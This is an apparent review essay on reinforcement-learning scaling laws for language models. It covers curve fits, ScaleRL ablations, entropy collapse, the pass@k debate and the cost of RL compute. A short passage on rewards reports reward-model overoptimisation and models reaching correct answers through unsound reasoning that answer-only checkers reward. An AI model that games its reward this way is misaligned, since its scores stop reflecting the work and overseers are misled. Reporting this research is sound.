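Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, show how the two formulas are related. Near any point on the sigmoid, the curve is approximately a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, and the slope in points per tenfold increase is

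2.3 × B × (R − R0) × (A − R)/(A − R0)

In the example, the slope is 23 points per tenfold increase in compute when the pass rate is 40%, 17 points at 50% and 8 points at 56%. A log-linear "law" fitted to part of a run therefore describes only that part, because the slope would be different earlier or later even if nothing about the model's training had changed.

### The 100,000-hour forecast

Khatri and colleagues trained mainly on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these for validation, and every 100 training steps the model wrote 16 answers to each. To fit the curve, they tried ceilings from 45% to 80% in steps of half a point, each with 100 possible midpoints. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems, because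 scores rose unusually fast at first and sometimes stalled.

In the main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the later scores followed the extended curve closely. Refitting to the whole run moved the ceiling to 65.5%, a change well within the team's 2-point margin of error. They based that margin on three separate runs of a smaller version of the experiment, whose ceilings were within 1.5 points of their average.

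They also tried a power law that approaches a ceiling, the kind of curve common in pre-training. Fitted to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the scores before 5,000 hours lowered this to 74%, while the sigmoid's ceiling stayed at 64.5%. Far above the sigmoid's midpoint, the two formulas are almost identical, and the gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B). The power law fails at lower compute because it can't represent the slow improvement at the start of training.

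The forecast is impressive as engineering, but it is an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests. The fitted curve had a midpoint of about 10,900 hours and a B of 1.70, which put the model at 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add about 3 points at most, and a forecast of no further improvement would have been nearly as accurate. The test does count against a log-linear trend, because a trend line from the midpoint through the 50,000-hour score would have predicted about four times as much further improvement.

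The team's other forecasts also started late. The team fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and forecast the scores up to 45,000 hours. By the published constants, Scout had made 90% of its gain when the forecast began. The standard 8-billion-parameter runs were at about the same stage at 8,000 hours, where the team's fit ended and its forecast to 16,000 hours began. These results show that a sigmoid describes the approach to a ceiling well. They are much weaker evidence that someone can predict the ceiling from the steep part of the curve, where a forecast would save the most compute.

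Most pre-training forecasts extrapolate from small models to a large one. Here, all the points come from one model at different stages of one run, so the forecast is closer to extrapolating a large pre-training run from its own early results. A team that wants to forecast RL for a new model therefore still has to start training that model. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, which avoids the mismatched schedules that Hoffmann's team criticised in Kaplan's work.

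### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

The curve was mainly meant for comparing training recipes. A recipe that improves faster can look better in a short run but end up behind a slower one with a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues say in their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" first changed one design choice at a time in a basic recipe, using runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. It then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run.

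| Choice in ScaleRL | Effect when added to a basic recipe | Effect of reversing it in ScaleRL (8-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% | Similar ceiling |
| A loss function called CISPO instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77 |
| Sending each update to the chips that write answers immediately (PipelineRL) | Much faster, with a similar or slightly higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, but slower |
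| Leaving out problems with all answers right or all wrong | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Scaling rewards by their spread across the whole batch | Little change | Similar ceiling |

The arithmetic matters because the chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training method uses the ratio between these probabilities. CISPO and DAPO differ in how they limit the effect of tokens whose probability has changed a lot since the model generated the answer. Changing the limit in DAPO changed the ceiling, while CISPO gave similar results over a wide range of limits.

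What determines the ceiling differs between the two columns. More precise arithmetic raised it by 9 points in the basic recipe but barely changed it in ScaleRL, perhaps because CISPO had already made training less sensitive to numerical errors. The added precision still helped the larger Scout model. The paper's main text says PipelineRL mostly affects speed, while an appendix lists it among the few choices that move the ceiling. With a margin of 2 points, either description could be right.

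I trust the second column more for the finished recipe, because the first set of runs was short and the basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours. Even with ScaleRL's constants, a run of 4,000 hours achieves only about 70% of the possible gain.

Longer answers and larger batches raised the fitted ceiling of ScaleRL. Increasing the token limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 hours to 11,300. Increasing the batch from 768 answers to 2,048 had almost the same effect. At 10,000 hours, the standard run would have made 93% of its gain and the other two less than half of theirs, so a team comparing them then would have picked the standard settings, which are worse for a long run. A larger model also raised the fitted ceiling, which was 71% for Scout.

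The team also fitted curves to versions of four published recipes (DeepSeek, DAPO, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax), and ScaleRL had a higher ceiling than all of them. MiniMax's recipe followed its forecast when the team extended the run. The DeepSeek-style run became unstable after 6,000 hours as more answers hit the length limit before finishing. Across the team's experiments, cutting off 10% to 15% of answers typically made training unstable, and performance didn't recover without intervention. A sigmoid can't represent this drop in performance, because the pass rate it predicts never falls.

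### What the ceiling applies to

The fitted ceiling applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. All 1,000 validation problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve measures how well the model solves new problems similar to those it trained on. This is a sensible way to test a scaling law for either pre-training or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much the improvement carries over to other tasks.

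Khatri and colleagues found that AIME scores rose along with the validation scores in their largest runs. In runs with small batches, however, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the validation score kept rising. A developer looking only at the validation curve would have thought training was still working.

The evidence also covers few models and subjects. Almost all the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, Scout was the only larger model, and most of the training was on mathematics. A run that combined mathematics and code produced a predictable curve for each, with ceilings of 59.5% and 61.5%. The curve for code was much less steep, with a B of 1.09 compared with 2.05 for mathematics, so constants fitted on one subject can't be used for another. The team lists laws that include model size, pre-training compute and the amount of RL data as future work.

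### Tests and rival formulas from 2026

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid and the log-linear trend. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

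On average, both formulas explained over 99% of the variation in the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, so the sigmoid predicted its average score better and the line increasingly overshot. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics tests than for coding and planning tests. These results show that a good early fit doesn't indicate which formula will forecast better, but two runs of one model are too few to show which kinds of training data lead to early flattening.

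Cheng and colleagues also explain this mathematically. In their simplified model, answering a question involves choosing a strategy and executing it, and RL makes the language model choose valid strategies more often. They prove that both formulas approximate the resulting curve over a short enough range. The error they calculate stays below 1% while the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points. Until a run changes that probability by more than 30 points, a team would do better to fit both formulas and report both forecasts. In the earlier example, the forecasts would range from 56% to 60% for 90,000 hours and from 59% to 70% for 270,000.

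Shen and colleagues chose the straight line because they couldn't estimate most of their ceilings. They pre-trained small models on human chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles, which made it practical to vary both stages. Only the models with 20 million parameters trained for long enough to level off. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with a lower pre-training loss generally had higher ones. The researchers estimate that finding the larger models' ceilings would take roughly ten times as much RL compute per run.

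They then built a formula that predicts the RL line from a model's size, pre-training tokens and pre-training loss, the kind of law that Khatri's team had left for later. They tested it by removing all the runs of one model size at a time, refitting the formula and predicting the missing runs. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest, which had 680 million parameters. That last case matters most to developers because it involves predicting results for a model larger than any in the fit. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same general pattern.

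Other teams have used the sigmoid with some success. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted it to a model's cumulative solve rate and reports that leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%. The paper still treats such fits as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the sigmoid described most runs, but some unstable ones didn't fit. For those, the paper used the highest score before the collapse as the ceiling. This is reasonable for ranking recipes, but it makes the ceiling an observed score rather than a prediction that can be tested.

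A related study, *EdgeBench* (2026), followed five models as they learned from task environments for 12 hours. The sigmoid fitted the average over 134 tasks very well, slightly better than other common S-curves, and the fit improved as the researchers averaged over more tasks. Some of the smoothness of RL curves may likewise come from averaging over many problems. If so, a forecast for one skill would be less reliable than one for the whole test.

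The ceiling can also depend on how a team divides its compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test from 8 to 2,048 answers per problem. The pass rate rose quickly but levelled off early with few answers, and kept improving for longer with more, although the benefit of adding answers stopped at about 512 in one set of experiments. Khatri's team had found almost no effect, but it tried only 8 to 32 answers and reduced the number of problems to keep the batch the same size. The *IsoCompute* curves use only the points at which a run set a new record. This is suitable for studying the best attainable score, but it hides any decline and makes training look smoother than it was.

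Some researchers have proposed other formulas. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a power law across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a more general formula to extrapolate results from Starpilot, a video game.

Changing the measure of performance can remove the ceiling. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on Starpilot and another game, Craftax. They compared every pair of agents on the same game levels, counted the higher score as a win and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. Elo has no maximum, so it can keep rising log-linearly with compute. It rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent trained with ten times the compute wins about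 four times in five. The trend held up to 100 times the compute used for the fit, while the average game score didn't extrapolate reliably.

These agents were small networks, not language models, and a developer can't tell from an Elo rating how many problems a model will solve. In Craftax, the best model size also sometimes fell as compute grew, contrary to the trend. Zheng and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

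## Where reinforcement learning gains flatten or fail

A sigmoid fitted to an RL run can predict where the pass rate will level off, but not why. The model may be too small, its answers may have become too alike, the checker may reward the wrong thing, or too few of the problems may be the right difficulty. A developer needs to know the cause because more compute helps with only some of these.

### Model size and the number of problems

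Tan and colleagues measured the effect of model size in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, going from easy to hard, and tested them on 500 others. They fitted a law to the error rate L, the share of test problems a model gets wrong:

log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), where k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

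C is the RL compute, and k(N) sets how fast errors fall for a model with N parameters. Larger models have a higher k, but k cannot exceed K. The middle column below uses the constants for base models, K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. The last column gives the pass rates after the team trained each model to convergence.

| Parameters | Cut in error rate from ten times the RL compute | Final pass rate |
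|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 10% | 34% |
| 14 billion | 14% | 45% |
| 32 billion | 20% | 54% |
| 72 billion | 25% | 61% |
| No limit | 30% | not applicable |

Going from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters doubled the benefit of extra RL compute, but going from 32 billion to 72 billion added only 5 points. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one because a smaller model gets through more training steps. But the evidence for a limit is thin, since only one model had more than 32 billion parameters.

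The team fitted these constants without the largest model and closely predicted that model's k. This is a harder test than the one Khatri's team used, which extended a single model's curve. But the law has no formula for E(N), so it can predict how fast a larger model's errors will fall but not how many it will make at the start. Llama 3 models followed the same formula with a lower maximum k. Even a very large Llama 3 model would cut its errors by only 16% to 19% for ten times the compute, compared with 26% to 30% across the Qwen2.5 fits.

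The law also has no floor, which implies that enough compute would solve every problem. This implication is doubtful because the measured curves were slightly S-shaped. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues give an alternative formula that combines a floor with a sigmoid. When they fitted it to the first 30% of each run, it closely matched the rest.

Running out of new problems seems to matter less in RL than running out of new text does in pre-training. The team kept the total amount of training fixed while using smaller and smaller sets of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but at 100 times the model overfitted. RL may tolerate more repetition because the model writes new answers on each pass.

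When a model overfits, its success rate keeps rising on the training problems but not on new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems for 20 passes. After the fifth pass, its success rate rose from 69% to 77% on those problems but stayed at about 72% on new ones.

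### Loss of variety in the answers

RL makes rewarded answers more likely, so a model gradually concentrates on approaches that already work. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Entropy is 0.69 when the probability is split equally between two tokens and zero when one token has all of it. A model with almost no entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, so its attempts at a problem are all correct or all wrong, and GRPO can't learn from them.

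Cui, Zhang and colleagues found a simple relation between entropy (H) and test score (R) in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025):

R = b − a·e^H

The constants a and b come from the fit. The predicted ceiling is b − a, the score when entropy reaches zero. For example, if a is 20 points, b is 60 and entropy starts at 0.6, the score starts at 24%, reaches 36% when entropy has fallen by 73%, and can't exceed 40%. A 2025 blog post about the study reports a similar pattern in real runs. Across eleven models, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

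Entropy falls when an update raises the probability of an already likely token, and rises when an update raises the probability of a rare one. Most rewarded tokens were already likely, so entropy keeps falling unless developers intervene.

One remedy, the DAPO recipe's "clip-higher" setting, raises the limit on how much a single update can increase a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *CE-GPPO* (2025) explains that raising the limit lets more high-entropy tokens influence training. Cui's team instead restricts updates to the tokens that lower entropy most. Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to them. The team's results, from verl's *Recipe* (2025), are average scores on seven mathematics tests.

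| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

By the time entropy levelled off in the ordinary run, it was more than ten times higher in the run with KL-Cov. KL-Cov also scored higher, which suggests that the ceiling b − a is set by the training recipe, not the model.

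Entropy is more useful as a warning sign than as a predictor of how an RL run will turn out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL runs, describes a run without Clip-Cov that maintained its entropy while its accuracy fluctuated. Another run, with Clip-Cov, did well early, but its answers later became much shorter. Low entropy isn't always harmful. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy, without an answer key, and reports better reasoning.

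### New ability or more reliable ability

The loss of variety led to a dispute about whether RL teaches a model anything new. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2%. Its average pass@1 across the two is 6%, but with 256 attempts at each it would almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the 10% to 90% and lowers the 2% to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

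*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its RL-trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. One base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version solved. The team concluded that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what RL can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did not have this limit.

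With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting only attempts whose reasoning is also correct, and argues that RL does encourage correct reasoning. But Yue's team had already checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the RL-trained model for 23, so luck doesn't seem to explain the base models' advantage on these problems.

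Chen and colleagues also find that pass@256 falls, but they attribute this to training too long on problems the model can already solve. A standard run makes eight attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in eight would almost certainly succeed within 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 and can only make the answers more alike. From the fifth training pass to the twentieth, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

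When the team trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because changing the supposed cause also changed the effect. Ordinary GRPO couldn't do this, because the training has to make wrong answers less likely even when there is no right answer to compare them with.

The team also found that during ordinary RL, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so these failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve the problems. For some of them, RL may only have made an existing ability more reliable, for example by raising the chance of success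 from 0.1% to 1%.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) provides a clearer example of new ability. Before RL, a model that handles images and text never solved mazes of five or more steps, even with 512 attempts. RL extended its range from two steps to about six. The task is narrow, but RL seems to have done more than choose among solutions the base model was already finding.

The dispute is partly about how many attempts a base model should get before a problem counts as beyond its ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would contain a correct solution, so they consider only practical numbers, up to about a thousand. By that standard, raising the chance of a correct solution from one in a million to one in two counts as a new ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026)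 describes a consensus that the result depends on the task. RL mostly improves reliability on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it.

If the sceptics are right, a base model's pass@k at large k is an upper limit on how far RL can raise pass@1. In their own experiments, pass@1 after training with each of six RL methods was still 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.

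### Plateaus that a new method can break

NVIDIA argued that most RL runs were too short, and that its longer runs, called ProRL, expanded what a model could solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) similarly argues that RL first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and can widen it later. But Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps and that further training made the model worse.

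One proposed explanation is that the model made only 16 attempts per problem. Rewarding the approaches that appear in those attempts can reduce the probability of correct approaches that don't appear. An approach the model uses 1% of the time is missing from 85% of groups of 16 attempts, but from fewer than 1% of groups of 512.

The team continued training the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose gains had flattened, now with 512 attempts per problem, and its mathematics scores began to rise again. The share of problems that produced a useful signal rose from 41% to 62%, according to NVIDIA, and the chips generated answers almost twice as fast because they handled the larger groups more efficiently. Yue's team had also tried increasing the number of attempts, but only from 8 to 32, and the base model still scored higher at large k.

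The model could therefore improve beyond ProRL's plateau. A performance ceiling fitted to the ProRL run would have been accurate for training with 16 attempts per problem but too low for training with 512. This result comes from one small model, though, and the gains from training with 512 attempts presumably flatten eventually too.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, improved finished models without further training. They took two checkpoints (copies of a model saved during a run), one that was accurate and one that gave shorter answers. They calculated how RL had changed each from the starting model, kept the main part of the accurate checkpoint's changes and filled in the rest from the other's. For the mathematics models, the merge took about 40 seconds on one chip.

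The merged model scored 54.17% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50.83% for the best of 19 checkpoints. Each score is based on four attempts at 30 problems, so the difference is only four correct answers out of 120. More convincingly, the merged model beat both of its sources on all nine mathematics tests, by an average of 2.1 points over the more accurate source. A second mathematics model improved on eight of nine. Yang and colleagues don't claim a scaling law, but their result suggests that the best checkpoint's score can slightly understate the gain available from a run's updates, even after the run's curve has flattened.

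### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

RL improves whatever the checker rewards, which may not be what the developer wants. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in 2022 using reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and optimised language models against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large model peaked and then fell, so by its measure further optimisation made the answers worse.

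A checker that compares an answer with a known solution is much harder to exploit. But if it checks only the final answer, it also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Yue's team read the RL-trained model's correct answers to six hard AIME problems and, for two of the problems, found none with sound reasoning. Six problems are too few to estimate how common this is. Developers can look for it by having someone check the reasoning in a sample of rewarded answers throughout the run. If the pass rate keeps rising while the share of those answers with sound reasoning falls, the reward is no longer a good measure of sound reasoning.

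A rising score doesn't prove that the model learned from correct rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied training with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right. In its main experiments, entropy fell steadily, much as it does with real rewards. In other experiments with random rewards, entropy rose and scores on new problems improved.

The paper explains the change in entropy with a model that chooses between two options. A random reward lowers entropy on average if the model chooses one of them between about 18% and 82% of the time, and raises entropy outside that range. Falling entropy is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning to reason. Researchers could train a second copy of the model with random rewards and attribute only the improvement beyond what that copy achieves to the checker.

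### Problems that are too hard or too easy

GRPO needs both successes and failures among its attempts at a problem. If each of N attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting both is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how many attempts are useful on average. The table shows the formula's values for several success rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
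|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 40% | 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 99% | 100% |

A single success among hundreds of failures is still a noisy signal. The team estimates that stable training on a problem the model solves 0.1% of the time may require at least 10,000 attempts.

As a model improves during training, fewer problems remain hard enough to be useful. In the 20-pass run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the share of training spent on problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. A developer who sees this share rising can add harder problems. If the pass rate then starts to improve again, the problem set caused the earlier plateau.

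Harder problems help only if the model can sometimes solve them. *CoScale-RL* first trains the model on several worked solutions to each problem, and starts RL once the model solves the problem at least 5% of the time. This method raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 2.6% to 14.2% on 200 held-out combinatorics and probability problems. The ScaleRL recipe from Khatri's team reached 5.8% after training on one solution per problem. Part of the advantage probably comes from distillation, because a stronger model wrote many of the extra solutions.

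Long tasks make the shortage worse. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each right 70% of the time, and only a fully correct result earns a reward. The model then succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, and a group of 16 attempts has about a 1% chance of containing a success. With 10 steps, that chance is 37%. Developers therefore often start with short or easy tasks and move to longer or harder ones as the model improves. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, concludes that taking a model beyond its teacher requires large-scale RL with this kind of curriculum. A curriculum doesn't always prevent failure. In *What Broke & Why*, the run whose answers later collapsed in length had used a curriculum that gradually increased the number of turns.

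### Skills outside the training problems

Reinforcement learning may improve only the skill being trained, even when performance on that skill keeps rising. Tan and colleagues trained models only on mathematics. The models improved on four other mathematics tests, from school problems to the AIME, but their scores on programming and science questions barely changed. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters. Similarly, in *CoScale-RL*, mathematics scores rose to an average of 3.8 times the original model's, but the score on a general reasoning test rose only from 6.0% to 6.8%, a change within the margin of error.

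When a model trains on several subjects at once, learning one skill can make it stop using another. Zheng and colleagues saw this happen in the game Craftax, where agents earn rewards both for defeating enemies and for entering a dungeon. The agents first learned to fight. They stopped once they had learned to reach the dungeon, which earned more, even though fighting still earned rewards.

The team suspects that this explains why a smaller network temporarily overtook a larger one. An agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need extra capacity, and a smaller network gets more practice for the same compute. Progress in Craftax also slowed at the highest compute levels. The last tenfold increase in compute added 98 Elo points rather than the 224 implied by the fitted trend, but the team trained only one network size at that scale.

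These agents were not language models, but a language model trained on mathematics, code and long tasks also has several sources of reward. Its average score could keep rising along a smooth curve while one skill declined, so developers need a separate curve for each skill.

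## What reinforcement learning compute has bought in leading models, and its price

Labs seldom publish both how much compute they used for RL and how much it improved their models. The few public figures come from launch videos, blog posts and one unusually open Chinese company.

### What the labs have disclosed

DeepSeek-R1-Zero has the clearest figure for RL compute. DeepSeek trained it with RL directly from its V3 base model, and the ScaleRL paper by Khatri's team puts the RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. This is a single total for one run, so it doesn't show a trend. The gain seems to have been large for the compute used. On the public ECI, Epoch AI scores the finished reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, 6.6 points above V3, which is about a year's progress at the rate of models without reasoning training. R1 also had other kinds of post-training, so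 the gain can't all be attributed to RL.

OpenAI has published the longest trend, in a chart from its launch video for o3 that continues o1's training curve. Ord reads the chart as showing a rise from about 26% to 88% on the AIME as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. The first 1,000-fold increase comes from o1 and the final tenfold increase from o3, and OpenAI may have changed more between the two models than the amount of RL.

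xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pre-training, but xAI did not show how performance changed as RL compute increased. The only way to estimate the effect is to compare Grok 3, which scored 139.1 on the ECI, with Grok 4, which scored 146.9. Grok 4 scored about the same as o3, although Ord notes that o3's RL is widely believed to have used much less compute than its pre-training. xAI's RL may have been less efficient, or both companies may have reached a point where more RL compute improved performance only slightly.

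Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows an RL curve for a recent commercial model. Pass@1 and pass@16 rose log-linearly on the training problems, and accuracy on held-out tasks rose smoothly. Meta calls the gains predictable, but it published no forecast made before the run.

The chart also measures RL in training steps and gives no FLOP or GPU-hours. A step takes more compute when the model writes longer answers, and the length of Muse Spark's answers changed during training. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on tests such as the AIME the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its answers again and improved further. A trend that is straight when plotted against steps could therefore curve when plotted against compute.

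Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without making its answers too alike. The result is weak evidence on that dispute, because Yue's team saw base models overtake RL-trained ones mainly when both had a hundred or more attempts, while Meta's result is for 16 attempts on problems the model had trained on.

### How Ord reaches his estimate

In October 2025 Ord argued that RL had produced large gains for little added compute only because labs started with so little RL. He starts from OpenAI's o1 charts, where 100 times the RL compute raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times the test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. He concludes that RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute for the same gain. Ten times the RL compute would then give about the same gain as three times the test-time compute,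 and going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

His own readings of the charts give figures below 10,000. One chart shows a rise of 33 points over a 100-fold increase in compute, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point rise takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. The o3 chart gives 15.5 points per tenfold increase, and so about 7,400 times the compute. 10,000 is a fair round number, but a small error in reading the slope changes the estimate a lot.

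Ord also checks the ratio against later models. On OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much RL. In turn, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on a coding test and a science test. The second comparison isn't independent support, because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 had, and Ord infers a tenfold increase over o3 from the pattern he is checking.

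He then compares RL with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times the test-time compute gives about the same benefit as 100 times the training compute. If RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute for the same gain, a gain as large as one of those GPT steps would take a million times the RL compute.

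This is the weakest part of the argument, because errors in the exponents multiply. If 100 times the test-time compute were enough to match 100 times the training compute, the estimate would fall from a million to 10,000. Using the unrounded slope from the o1 chart would lower the original estimate to about 280,000.

### Why the price rises when RL catches up with pre-training

The next table assumes that pre-training costs $400 million, the earlier estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and that RL compute costs the same per FLOP. By Ord's estimate, the extra RL compute in each row after the first improves the model about as much as letting it use three times as many reasoning tokens.

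| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Total training compute, relative to pre-training | Increase in total from the row above | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times | $36 million |
| Equal | 2 | 1.8 times | $360 million |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5 times | $3.6 billion |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2 times | $36 billion |

The RL scaling curve doesn't change when RL compute matches pre-training compute. Every tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the last, but the early ones barely affect the total cost of training. Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling that cost. Another millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would require a million data centres the size of the one that trained it, which had 200,000 GPUs.

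RL also increases the compute needed when people use the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base. Anthropic's figures support this assumption, since they show the same pre-training loss for both models. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts and used it to estimate the model's score with only as many tokens as the older model used. He attributes the improvement over the older model at that token count to RL, and the rest to longer reasoning.

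| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The reasoning on MATH Level 5 was up to 30 times as long, which makes each answer up to 30 times as expensive. A developer pays for training once, but for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Ord points out that a subscriber who pays about $1 a day won't pay $1,000 for a thousand times the test-time compute.

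Ord says that RL taught the model to use such long reasoning productively, so the split doesn't mean that customers could skip the RL and let the older model write more. The figures also come from one early pair of models with little RL. To find out what another tenfold increase in RL compute does, researchers would need two generations of models that differ only in RL, which outsiders don't have.

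### Replies to the cost argument

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from RL come largely with longer answers, but argues that the added cost falls quickly. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold per year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five to tenfold per year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

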